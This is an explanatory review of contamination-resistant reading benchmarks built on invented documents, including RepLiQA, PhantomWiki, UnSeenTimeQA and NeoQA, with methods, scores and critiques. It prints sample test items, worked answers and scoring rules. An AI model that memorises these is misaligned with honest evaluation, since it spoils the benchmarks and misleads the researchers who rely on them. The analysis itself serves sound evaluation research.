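Recall seems to understate accuracy on RepLiQA by a wide margin. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) used the benchmark to test systems in which one model call picks out passages and another writes an answer from them. Its two most accurate systems had a recall of about 65%, but a model acting as judge marked them correct on about 94% of answerable questions (more than 13,400 of roughly 14,200). Even if the judge was generous, the 2024 recall scores of around 60% don't mean that models misread 40% of the documents.

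For a fairer comparison, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, paired BoolQ's yes-or-no questions with versions in which the open model gpt-oss-120b had replaced real entities with invented ones. The replacement changed five models' accuracy by less than 2 points when the passage was supplied, but lowered it by 19 to 38 points when it was not. The invented names therefore removed the help models got from memory without making the passages noticeably harder to read.

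Most of the 2024 gap therefore probably came from the questions and the scoring. This evidence is indirect, because the models are newer and yes-or-no answers can't vary in wording. GPT-5's large drop on the HotpotQA questions that Liu and colleagues rewrote is evidence against this explanation, though damaged texts may account for some of the drop.

Unequal difficulty can also lower results on public documents. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a model trained on altered public documents improved less on tasks about public documents than on tasks about fictional ones. The researchers note that the public tasks may have been harder.

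### Model size and unanswerable questions

Larger models generally scored higher on TriviaQA, but Monteiro and colleagues found no clear pattern between size and score on RepLiQA. They report that GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o on RepLiQA's answerable questions, and suggest that size mainly helps a model recall facts.

This conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Extra words never lower recall, which favours a wordy model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they lower F1. GPT-4o had the best F1 of all 18 models, at 61.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 33.3. The larger model also had the higher F1 in the Claude 3, Command R and Llama 3 pairs, though Mistral Small beat Mistral Large. F1 isn't a pure measure of reading either, because it also depends partly on whether a model followed the request to be brief.

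Later results support a weaker version of the claim. Buchmann and Gurevych counted a RepLiQA reply as correct if its F1 was above 0.7. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters got 63% right and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion got 78%, but Llama 3.3 with 70 billion got only 79%. Li and colleagues found that scores on their news questions levelled off similarly, at about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Fairly small models can apparently already find one fact in a page or two of text.

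For the unanswerable questions, Monteiro and colleagues measured how often models replied "UNANSWERABLE", as instructed. Every model they tested did so more often with the document than without it, and the models often made up an answer instead. The prompts probably contributed to the difference. The prompt described the model as a research assistant when it included a document and as an "all knowing genius" when it didn't, which does little to encourage an "UNANSWERABLE" reply.

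Later models still had this problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, but a carefully written prompt helped.

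### All five parts are now public

Monteiro and colleagues expected the documents to end up in training data, so they divided them at random into five parts, called splits, and published one split at a time.

| Split | Release date |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June 2024 |
| 1 | 9 December 2024 |
| 2 | 10 February 2025 |
| 3 | 14 April 2025 |
| 4 | 9 June 2025 |

They asked researchers to test on the newest split, and they defined a measure of contamination:

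RepLiQA leakage gap = score on split 0 − score on the latest split

The splits are alike, so a model that has trained on none of them should score about the same on each. A clearly higher score on split 0 suggests that the model has trained on it. This comparison worked only while new splits were being released. All five are now public, and a model that has trained on all of them could score the same on each.

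Buchmann and Gurevych report some of the newest scores, on 2,087 questions from split 4. They gave each model 20 paragraphs, one of which contained the answer, then repeated the test without any paragraphs.

| Model | F1 with paragraphs | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.0 | 17.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.3 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 16.0 |

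GPT-5.2 does not seem to have memorised split 4, although it came out in December 2025, six months after the split. Without the paragraphs, it scored about the same as Llama 3.3, which came out six months before the split and can't have trained on it.

The scores with paragraphs are far above GPT-4o's 61.9 from 2024, but the two tests are not comparable. Buchmann and Gurevych used only questions whose answers appear word for word in the document, which removes most of the scoring problem. They also showed the models three worked examples. The five models scored much closer together than on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, where they ranged from 37.9 to 75.8. RepLiQA can still show whether a model reads a short text competently, but it no longer distinguishes well between strong models.

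### What human writing costs, and whether people did the writing

The workers together earned 620 rupees per document, or about $7.50 at the time. That comes to $1.50 per question and roughly $134,000 for the whole set, excluding the annotation company's charges. OKBench's automatically written news questions cost about a fifth of a cent each.

RepLiQA's human-made data contains some errors. In one batch of nine documents, questions were attached to the neighbouring document, and Monteiro and colleagues moved them back. *Highlight & Summarize* notes ten wrong labels in split 3. These numbers are small for a dataset of this size, but neither paper reports a full audit.

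Human writers should produce natural, varied prose that doesn't depend on any one model. A benchmark written by a model may fit that model's patterns. The annotation company said its writers did not use a language model.

There is good reason to doubt that people wrote all of the documents. Monteiro and colleagues searched them for stray brackets and found 25 that end with a note such as "No conclusion provided as requested", often mentioning a "user". The annotation company had reported no instruction to leave out conclusions. The notes look like the output of a chatbot whose user had asked for an article without a conclusion. Another 130 documents contain unfilled placeholders, such as "Your Company" or "Random Date After September 1, 2023". Results from a program for detecting machine-written text were inconclusive.

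The documents with these traces make up less than 1% of the set. But a trace remains only where a writer forgot to delete it, so the true share of machine-written documents could be much higher. Writers earned about $5 for 1,000 words of original fiction, which gave them a reason to take shortcuts.

RepLiQA would still test reading if its documents were machine-written. Models score low without the documents, which shows that the invented facts are still new to them. But machine-written documents would weaken the claim that the benchmark is independent of any model, and nobody knows which model's patterns it might favour.

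Some newer benchmarks are openly written with the help of models. Three native Japanese speakers used GPT-5 to help create *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests how well models answer from supplied documents. They reviewed the generated texts by hand and checked that no question could be answered from a model's existing knowledge alone. This is cheaper than writing everything by hand, and readers at least know which model was involved.

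## Fictional worlds generated by rules (PhantomWiki and UnSeenTimeQA)

RepLiQA has no unseen documents left to release, and writing more by hand is slow and expensive. A program can instead invent new people and documents for every test. A model can't have memorised facts about a world created for the test, so developers can publish the program without giving away the answers.

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) is a program of this kind from Cornell University. Its makers chose to invent everything because changing one real fact tends to require changing others. If someone moves Mozart's birth to 2025, Beethoven's article can no longer mention that the two might have met in 1787. PhantomWiki avoids such contradictions by producing all its articles from a single list of facts.

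### How PhantomWiki builds a world

The user chooses the number of people, and the program then works through four steps:

1. **Families.** It repeatedly picks a person and adds a parent or a child, within limits such as a maximum number of children, until the world is full. Each person gets a first name that fits their gender and a surname that fits their family, from about 15 million possible full names.
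2. **Friendships.** It makes any two people friends with the same fixed probability, a standard method known as the Erdős–Rényi model.
3. **Personal facts.** It gives each person a date of birth that is consistent with the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies.
4. **Articles.** It fills in fixed sentences, such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." An article has about 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average.

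The same world is very unlikely to come up twice. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and each pair may or may not be friends, so there are 2^1225 possible sets of friendships, a number with 369 digits.

Gong and colleagues also tried having Llama-3.3-70B write the articles to make them read more naturally, but the results contained factual errors. If an article names the wrong brother, a model that reads it correctly will be marked wrong, and finding such errors requires human reviewers or another model. The team therefore used only templates. NeoQA, the benchmark of invented news, does use a model to write its texts.

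### How it writes questions and computes answers

The questions come from a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with text until no symbols are left. In slightly simplified form, the rules are:

- *Question* → Who is *Person*? | What is *Fact*? | How many [relations] does *Start* have?
- *Fact* → the [attribute] of *Person*
- *Person* → the [relation] of *Start* | the person whose [attribute] is [value]
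- *Start* → *Person* | [name]

*Start* can turn back into *Person*, so a question can grow to any length. Gong and colleagues stopped at a depth that gives 50 templates and drew ten questions from each, for 500 questions per world.

A second program, written in the logic language Prolog, finds the answers. It contains the world's facts, such as `hobby("David", "birdwatching")`, and rules that define other relations. For example, `nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y)` means that Y is X's nephew if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. The grammar generates a Prolog query alongside each English question, so no program has to interpret the English. Prolog returns every answer that satisfies the query. The tested model is given only the articles.

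One of the examples in the prompts, from a world of 25 people, is "What is the occupation of the sister of the grandmother of Virgil Hackworth?" The grammar builds it by choosing "occupation", then "sister", then "grandmother", then the name. A reader can solve it as follows:

1. Virgil's article names his parents, Ricardo and Vicki Hackworth.
2. Ricardo has no mother in this world. Vicki's mother is Shelli Beltran, so Shelli is the only grandmother.
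3. Shelli's article names her sister, Stacia Toombs.
4. Stacia's article gives her occupation, actuary.

The articles list only close relatives, so the reader has to know that a grandmother is a parent's mother. The question names only Virgil, but answering it requires reading five articles, including Ricardo's, which is needed to rule out a second grandmother.

Some questions have several answers. Two people in the same world have meteorology as a hobby, so a question about the birth date of "the person whose hobby is meteorology" has two gold answers. PhantomWiki calculates F1 over whole answers instead of words, so a model that gives one of the two dates scores 2/3.

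### Scores by number of steps and size of world

Gong and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 with all the articles in the prompt, with only the four articles most similar to the question (RAG), and as agents that looked up articles one at a time. The table shows F1 in percent, with worked examples in every prompt.

| People in the world | Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
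|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All articles | 50.7 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 52.4 |
| 50 | RAG | 14.1 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| 50 | Agent | 38.7 | 35.8 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
| 500 | All articles | 41.0 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 19.7 |
| 500 | RAG | 7.3 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| 500 | Agent | 37.4 | 35.6 | 27.0 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | All articles | too long | too long | too long | too long |
| 5,000 | RAG | 7.0 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
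| 5,000 | Agent | 36.9 | 30.9 | 23.5 | 4.7 |

In worlds of 50 people, models given all the articles scored almost perfectly on the simplest questions, but their accuracy fell with each added reasoning step and was near zero at about 15. RAG's accuracy was near zero at only five steps. RAG searches once, using the words of the question, so it can find Virgil's article but is unlikely to retrieve the one about Stacia, whose name isn't in the question.

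World size mattered most for models that were given all the articles at once. When the world grew from 50 to 500 people, Llama's score dropped by almost half in this setup but barely changed when it worked as an agent. This is probably because an agent can request an article by its exact title, which is as easy among 5,000 articles as among 50. DeepSeek-R1-32B did badly as an agent, which Gong and colleagues attribute to weak tool use. Their limit of 4,096 tokens per reply may also have lowered its score, since reasoning models write long replies.

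Of the 50 question templates, 24 chain five or more relations, and the longest chains nine. The same models would have scored much higher on shorter questions, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that a model fails half of the questions a person might ask.

Generating a world of 1,000 people and its questions takes about three seconds on eight processor cores, and a world of a million takes just under four hours. Scores also vary little between worlds with the same settings, with a standard error of at most 3 points across three worlds. Researchers can therefore compare a model tested this year with one tested next year in a different world, which they can't safely do with news questions.

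Gong and colleagues call the benchmark resistant to memorisation but left testing this to future work.

### An audit of older benchmarks about time

PhantomWiki includes its characters' birthdays but few other events. Questions about when things happen are especially prone to contamination and outdated answers. In *UnSeenTimeQA*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) first used 1,500 questions to check how much memory helps on six existing time-based benchmarks.

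Three of the benchmarks, TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA, ask about careers and other dated facts from Wikipedia. Uddin and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions without an article, then with the original article, then with two altered versions. The first version replaced the correct answer, so that Lionel Messi played for "FC Aftermath" in 2010. The second also replaced the main person, so the question was about "Teo Tsiuri". The ranges in the table cover two sets of questions from each benchmark.

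| Benchmark | No article | Original article | Answer replaced | Answer and person replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | 39–44% | 71–74% | 52–56% | 37–46% |
| TempReason | 35–40% | 66–69% | 28–40% | 32–37% |
| MenatQA | 35–39% | 75–80% | 53–57% | 41–43% |

Uddin and colleagues conclude from the similarity between the first and last columns that GPT-4 answers from memory instead of reasoning about the text. This similarity is weak evidence, since GPT-4 has no memory of Teo Tsiuri and its correct answers in the last column must come mostly from reading. The drop of 28 to 39 points from the original articles is better evidence that memory had been helping. Some of the drop may come from damaged texts, because the program replaced only exact matches of a name, although a manual check found few inconsistencies.

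The other three, FreshQA, RealTimeQA and TAQA, relied on recent facts. Uddin and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-4 a set of 150 questions from each, with answers as of 2023, but no documents. The version with a December 2023 cut-off answered 2 to 2.8 times as many correctly as the version with a September 2021 cut-off.

### Invented delivery schedules

UnSeenTimeQA uses questions about package deliveries instead of careers and news. The deliveries come from a logistics problem in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. In this problem, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. A planning program finds a valid sequence of loading, driving, flying and unloading. Another program gives each event a random duration and describes it with one of several templates. This second program also tracks every package, so it can compute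 the answer to any question about where a package is.

One short example has three events, with the locations here renamed A and B.

| Event | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Package p2 goes into truck t1 at A | 9:15 PM | 9:46 PM |
| Package p1 goes into truck t1 at A | 9:49 PM | 10:21 PM |
| Truck t1 drives from A to B | 10:34 PM | 11:13 PM |

The benchmark asks three types of question about such schedules:

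- **Static:** "Where is the package p2 at 09:47 PM?" The package is in the truck and the truck is still at A, so both "t1" and "A" are correct.
- **Relative:** Where is p1 two hours before 12:36 AM? That is 10:36 PM, when the truck is on the road, so the answer is "t1".
- **Hypothetical:** If loading p1 starts 42 minutes late, where is p2 at 11:41 PM? Every later event moves by 42 minutes, so the truck drives from 11:16 to 11:55 PM. The answer is "t1", although on the original schedule the truck would already have reached B.

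UnSeenTimeQA has four difficulty levels. Easy schedules give the start and end of each event, and medium ones give the start and duration. Hard schedules give only durations, and the question supplies one starting time. In one hard example, loading p2 starts at 6:07 PM and the question asks where p2 is at 9:22 PM. The first six events take 14, 51, 14, 44, 50 and 22 minutes, 195 minutes in total. The sixth event, loading p2 into an aeroplane, therefore ends at 9:22 PM, so both the aeroplane and its location are correct answers.

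The hard level has a serial version, where events happen one after another, and a parallel version, where some overlap. If two packages take 20 and 30 minutes to load and are loaded at the same time, the truck can leave after 30 minutes instead of 50.

The questions in UnSeenTimeQA are about time, but their answers don't change from year to year because each question includes a clock time and the schedule needed to answer it. Each schedule covers less than 24 hours, so a clock time refers to only one moment. This also means the benchmark doesn't test reasoning over months or years.

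### How models did on the schedules

Uddin and colleagues tested five models on 10,800 questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three of the models and for three people who each answered a sample of 15 questions per level.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard, serial | Hard, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.9 | 63.7 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6 | 89.9 | 38.4 | 39.7 |
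| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 92.9 | 49.8 | 42.9 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 84.4 |

Accuracy drops sharply when the start times are missing. On the easier levels, a model can look for the event nearest the time in the question. On the hard levels, it has to add up a long list of durations, and omitting one can make the total wrong. In the errors that Uddin and colleagues examined, GPT-4o most often skipped an event in serial schedules (60% of errors) and treated simultaneous events as consecutive in parallel schedules (70%).

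These models are now old, and newer reasoning models are probably much better at this kind of bookkeeping. For a related task, Zhou (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, generated 1,200 puzzles about how time intervals relate, such as whether one comes before or during another. Across eight reasoning models, performance still fell almost in a straight line as the puzzles got harder (a correlation of about −0.96).

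UnSeenTimeQA protects better against memorisation when researchers use its public generator to make new questions, since later models may have trained on the 10,800 published ones. The published questions have limited variety because they use only ten planning scenarios. In several of the printed examples, the same six packages travel the same route at different times.

### Can a model learn to search in an invented world?

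If fictional worlds test a useful skill, practising in them should help with real documents. The Cornell group tried this in *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, September 2026). They trained four small models (about 3 to 7 billion parameters) as search agents in a PhantomWiki world of 1,000 people. Each model received a question without any articles and had to write search queries, each returning three articles. The training used about 55,000 questions with chains of up to seven relations. The model made eight attempts at each question, and reinforcement learning made attempts with better final answers more likely.

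They then tested the models on questions about real Wikipedia text. The table lists F1 scores before and after training. FRAMES, the newest and hardest benchmark in the table, has questions that need 2 to 15 steps.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 30.3 → 56.4 | 21.9 → 39.4 | 12.6 → 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 → 64.1 | 29.1 → 66.7 | 24.5 → 44.7 | 16.2 → 35.4 |
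| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 11.5 → 37.5 | 9.4 → 35.9 | 6.8 → 23.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 → 47.6 | 21.8 → 42.3 | 17.9 → 27.2 | 14.1 → 21.6 |

The training contained no facts that could help with these questions, so the models must have learned something about how to search. Part of what they learned may be the required answer format. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, rewarded models only for putting their answers in the right tags. That alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 2 to 43 F1 on HotpotQA, though it made little difference to the Qwen3 models. Llama-3.2-3B started from such low scores in the September study that it may also have had trouble with the format.

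A comparison with training on real questions largely avoids this problem, because both kinds of training teach the format. Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on 55,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In one pair of training runs, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.1 on HotpotQA after training on the real questions and 62.2 after training on fictional ones. On FRAMES, it scored higher after the fictional training, at 34.9 compared with 30.7.

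They argue that training on real data ties a model to an old copy of Wikipedia, so training on fictional data works better for newer material. The evidence for this is mixed. SynthWorlds, a benchmark made from 2025 data, has one version with real names and another with invented names. On the real names, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.2 after training on real data and 40.3 after training on fictional data. On the invented names, it scored 33.8 and 41.8, respectively. For Llama and Phi, training on fictional data did not fully match training on real data on the newer benchmarks.

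The skill therefore carried over to real text, but only in a limited kind of search. For most of the benchmarks, the agents searched a collection of the needed paragraphs and some distractors. When Kabra and colleagues combined all the collections into one, the trained Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 2 points on average, and Llama-3.2-3B lost about 5. They did not test larger models or search on the open web.

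### What the templates cost

PhantomWiki's articles are not much like real documents. They give each fact in a short sentence with the person's full name, and list a man's brother twice, as a sibling and as a brother. Real articles use pronouns and nicknames, leave things implied and sometimes contradict each other. The invented facts can also be absurd. Barabara Beltran, for example, is a broadcast engineer born in the year 989. A high score shows that a model can follow a chain of facts, but gives little evidence that it could find those facts in a company report. RepLiQA is a better test of that because its articles are a page long.

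A model can also learn the template. After training, the search agents scored as well in a new world of 1,000 people as in the world they had trained in. Kabra and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the agents had not just memorised facts. But it also means a new world doesn't remove the advantage of practising on the generator. Comparing scores on an old and a new world, as RepLiQA proposed for its parts, would not reveal this practice, because it helps equally in both.

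Such practice does not always build a more general skill. In the March 2026 study, Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate worked solutions to template-made arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on new problems from the same generator rose from 14% to 77%, but its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 59.4 to 57.6. When they used reinforcement learning on the same problems instead, accuracy reached 85% and HotpotQA F1 rose to 66.6. A large gain on a generated test therefore does not by itself show that a model has improved at other tasks.

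Generated questions can teach agents bad habits. In one version of PhantomEnvironments, the questions described people by details such as a job or a date of birth. Those details were so rare that agents could often find the right article by pasting the whole question into the search box. Agents trained on this version kept doing so with real questions. One was asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". It searched for nearly the same sentence six times and gave the wrong song. An agent trained on plain chains first found that the performer was Julian Lennon, then found "Hey Jude".

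Generating new people does not stop models from relying on learned templates or shortcuts like this one. To prevent that, the developers have to write new rules by hand that change the sentences and the types of question.

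## Invented news stories written by a language model (NeoQA)

PhantomWiki uses fixed sentences because a language model introduced factual errors when it wrote the articles. Glockner and colleagues accepted that risk with NeoQA and had GPT-4o write nearly all of it, including the plots, characters, news articles and questions. The articles read far more like real documents than PhantomWiki's, but the team had to build many checks to catch the model's mistakes.

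### How GPT-4o writes a story

NeoQA consists of timelines. Each timeline is a story told in ten events, with the same invented people and organisations throughout. The steps are as follows:

1. **Seed summary.** A model lists 20 news genres, 20 types of event for each genre and ten one-sentence summaries for each type, which makes 4,000 summaries. The team drew 15 of them at random. One is about a pop-up restaurant that serves fusion desserts.
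2. **Outline.** GPT-4o writes a dated outline of ten sentences, each with a single fact, and then adds up to two sentences of detail after each one. A further prompt looks for contradictions with earlier events and corrects them.
3. **Entities.** GPT-4o lists the new names in the outline, and a program searches Wikipedia for each. If the search finds a match, GPT-4o has to invent another name, until nothing comes up. It then writes a profile of each entity and updates it after every event. The food blogger Selvia Renek, for example, was born in 1992 and has a degree in journalism.
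4. **Next event.** GPT-4o proposes several different continuations, and the program picks one at random. GPT-4o turns that one into three versions that rule each other out, and the program again picks one at random. The chosen version is the seed summary for the next event.

The random draws are meant to keep GPT-4o from retelling a real story under new names. GPT-4o has probably read about restaurants that misled customers about their suppliers, and without the draws it could reproduce one of those scandals. A model being tested could then recognise the scandal and answer from memory, just as it could recognise Napoleon in Corvin Drast.

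If one of the three versions matched the real scandal at each of the nine steps between events, the chance of drawing the matching version every time would be (1/3)^9, or about 1 in 20,000. Once the story departs from the real one, GPT-4o has to build on the departure, because it is given all the earlier events when it writes the next one.

This number overstates the protection. GPT-4o is told to keep the same topic, tone, impact and date in all three versions, so they differ only in detail. Larger changes of direction can come only from the earlier draw, and a familiar plot can still return after the program passes over it. In the restaurant story, the program passed over a continuation in which the restaurant suspended its business for an internal audit, but four months into the story Renek is writing about the findings of an audit.

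Glockner and colleagues didn't compare the finished stories with real events, and they acknowledge that some stories may resemble real ones. Most of the questions ask about small details, though, which are unlikely to match a real case even when the plot does.

### Which dates the stories carry

GPT-4o generated the dates. The prompt, which includes two sample dates (in December 2024 and June 2025), instructs the model to give a full date that fits the earlier events. The restaurant story runs from 15 March to 1 August 2024. A story about a footballer takes place in June 2025, one about public art is under way in January 2026, and another mentions field tests planned for October 2027.

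These dates all fall after GPT-4o's stated cut-off of October 2023, but NeoQA has no date offset. It hardly needs one, because its stories aren't based on a real sequence of events whose dates a model might remember.

### Articles and questions

GPT-4o wrote the articles in the style of four imaginary newspapers, one sensational, one objective, one progressive and one conservative. It wrote three articles per newspaper about each event, and each article covers a different selection of sentences from the outline. The 15 timelines contain 150 events, so there are 1,800 articles, averaging about 356 tokens each. Glockner and colleagues released the data in encrypted form.

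The data records which facts each article contains, so a program can give a model all the information needed to answer a question, or remove every article that mentions a particular fact. NeoQA has four types of question, shown here with shortened examples from the restaurant story.

| Type | Number | Example | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 839 | What did the author of the #SourcingScandal article question about the ethical certification programme? | If the articles contain both facts |
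| Time-span | 678 | How many days passed between the announcement of the public forum and the forum itself? | If the articles contain both dates |
| False premise | 2,879 | What did that author question about the cost of the programme? | Never |
| Uncertain specificity | 2,952 | What did that author question about the programme's ability to stop exploitative labour practices? | Never |

To answer the multi-hop question, a model has to find in an April article that Renek wrote the #SourcingScandal piece, and in a July article that she doubted whether the programme was robust enough to deal with systemic problems. Each question has seven options: the correct answer, five wrong answers and "Unanswerable".

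A false-premise question is supposed to contradict the articles, while an uncertain-specificity question adds a detail that they neither confirm nor rule out. The cost example is arguably in the wrong group, since Renek could have questioned the cost as well. A question from the football story has a clearer false premise, because it attributes a sports psychologist's remark to somebody else. The correct choice is "Unanswerable" for both types, so a question in the wrong group doesn't change a model's score.

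Unanswerable questions are especially informative in an invented world. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a HotpotQA question that asks how far Shenley Hall's parish is from central London. If the documents give the parish's distance but not the house's location, a model may still know where the house is, and its answer would be justified. In NeoQA, a model can learn that Selvia Renek wrote the #SourcingScandal article only from the documents, so if they omit that fact, a model that answers is guessing.

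### How well the checks worked

GPT-4o wrote 2,639 answerable questions, and Glockner and colleagues removed 1,122 of them (42.5%) after checking them. GPT-4o had access to the whole story while writing, so some questions depended on more than the two sentences chosen as evidence. To find these, they gave GPT-4o only those two sentences and discarded the 926 questions it failed to answer. They removed another 196 questions about time spans because GPT-4o could answer them with some or all of the evidence missing. Many of these stated a needed date as an assumption. They also removed the unanswerable questions derived from the discarded ones.

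A separate model compared the articles with the outlines. It classified a sentence's information as present in 98.1% of the cases where the article should contain it, and as absent in 92.2% of the cases where the article should omit it.

Human annotators then checked 350 questions, with three assigned to each. The majority agreed with NeoQA's answer 94% of the time. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.516 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement).

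| Type | Questions checked | Majority agreed with NeoQA | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 100 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Time-span | 50 | 98% | 0.55 |
| False premise | 100 | 93% | 0.39 |
| Uncertain specificity | 100 | 87% | 0.39 |

The annotators had an easier task than the models. For unanswerable questions, they saw two sentences instead of dozens of articles and chose between two answers, each with a justification written by a language model. They still chose a different answer from NeoQA's on 13% of the uncertain-specificity questions. Some of a model's errors on this type may therefore be reasonable readings, and small score differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

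### A score that penalises guessing

The test set contains 1,157 answerable items and 4,802 unanswerable ones, because the program reuses each question with different articles missing. A model that always chose "Unanswerable" would be right about 81% of the time. To prevent this, Glockner and colleagues use the harmonic mean of two accuracies, *a* on answerable items and *u* on unanswerable items:

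Score = 2 × *a* × *u* / (*a* + *u*)

This is the same formula as F1, with the two accuracies in place of precision and recall. A model that gets 80% of answerable items and 20% of unanswerable ones right scores 2 × 80 × 20 / 100 = 32, whereas the ordinary average is 50. A model that always or never declines scores zero. Random choice among the seven options scores 14.3.

### What the models scored

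Glockner and colleagues tested seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and gave each one all the news up to the date of the question. For answerable questions, this averaged 83 articles, of which about eight were relevant. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, but only on a sample of 499 items because of the cost. The table gives the overall score and the accuracy in percent for six of the eight models.

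| | Phi-3 medium (14B) | Phi-3.5 MoE | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4 Turbo (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 19.9 | 32.4 | 31.5 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| Multi-hop | 79.7 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 88 |
| Time-span | 53.8 | 44.7 | 42.9 | 66.0 | 67.3 | 84 |
| Multi-hop, fact missing | 16.6 | 16.5 | 26.7 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| Time-span, fact missing | 17.1 | 54.3 | 23.1 | 41.0 | 62.1 | 58 |
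| False premise | 8.3 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 15 |
| Uncertain specificity | 5.5 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 32.7 | 26.7 | 15 |

Qwen2.5-32B had the best score, at 53.2. GPT-4 Turbo was clearly better at finding answers and would have come first on a test with only answerable questions, but it scored lower overall because it seldom declined to answer.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the smallest Phi-3 model's score from 12.9 to 41.9, mainly because it more often declined to answer, but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score from 53.2 to 48.2.

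Part of the difficulty comes from irrelevant articles. In a separate experiment, Glockner and colleagues started with only the relevant articles and added up to 80 others. All the models did best with none added, and most of the drop in performance came with the first 20. So a model that can detect that a fact is missing from two articles may fail to do so when given many more.

### When the linking fact is missing

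The articles supplied with a multi-hop question can lack the fact that contains the answer, the fact that links the two steps, or both. In the restaurant story, the program can remove every article that identifies Renek as the author of the #SourcingScandal piece but keep the July article about her doubts. The correct choice is then "Unanswerable", because the remaining articles don't identify the author.

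Models did worst on these cases. When they failed to decline, they chose the answer that would have been correct with the link in place 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When the answer itself was missing, their errors were more often one of the wrong options.

Most models did not follow their instructions, which were to decline unless the articles settled the question with certainty. Renek is a critic of the programme, so a person who had to bet on one of the options might well choose her doubts too.

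A correct answer to an answerable question doesn't show that a model combined two facts if the model gives the same answer without the link. For most models, getting the complete version right correlated with getting the version without the link wrong, most strongly for Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of −0.37). The multi-hop accuracies of around 80% therefore overstate how much multi-step reasoning took place. MuSiQue excludes question pairs that a model could solve without the linking name, but NeoQA has no such filter.

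Leaving out one link is a different test from leaving out all the evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reports a similar distinction in fact-checking, where a model must label scientific claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The researchers trained the small model DeBERTa on different kinds of "not enough evidence" examples and tested it on 54 difficult, human-checked cases. It recognised 69% of the cases when trained on related passages that fell just short of settling the claim, 22% when trained on random irrelevant passages, and none when trained on placeholder text. The sample is small, but the differences are large. A model that declines to answer when it has no relevant document may still answer when a document falls just short of supporting an answer.

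### Evidence from newer models

The models in the NeoQA experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably do much better on the time-span questions, which are mostly date arithmetic. It is less clear whether they would be more reliable at declining to answer. Two of NeoQA's makers also worked on *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of the same skill. Even frontier models' accuracy at declining fell below 50% on its tasks with several documents. Some models were overconfident and others too cautious.

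False premises also remained a problem with real news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), frontier models correctly answered more than 90% of well-formed questions about recent events. The researchers then added a small error, such as the wrong person or date, to questions about US and Canadian news and tested four of the models on them. In the vast majority of cases, the models accepted the error and gave a confident answer based on it. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that larger models are hardly better at declining to answer, though models released since spring 2026 may have improved.

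### Why GPT-4 Turbo could guess the answers

NeoQA's main weakness is that GPT-4 Turbo could answer its multi-hop questions well above chance without reading the articles. Glockner and colleagues tested this by withholding the articles and removing the "Unanswerable" option, which left four answers and a 25% chance of guessing correctly. GPT-4 Turbo got 24.4% of the time-span questions right, as expected for a benchmark of invented facts, but 53.6% of the multi-hop questions.

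If a model could answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy of 53.6% corresponds to a *k* of about 38%, even though the questions are about invented people.

GPT-4 Turbo can't have memorized the answers, since the stories were new. Glockner and colleagues looked through the questions it got right and found no obvious clues. They hypothesize that the text is predictable to a related model. GPT-4o wrote each story by repeatedly choosing likely next words, and GPT-4 Turbo, which comes from the same company, probably assigns high probability to similar words. Given four possible names for a sculpture, it may rate the one GPT-4o used in the story as the most likely. Durations are harder to guess this way because they follow from the dates in the story.

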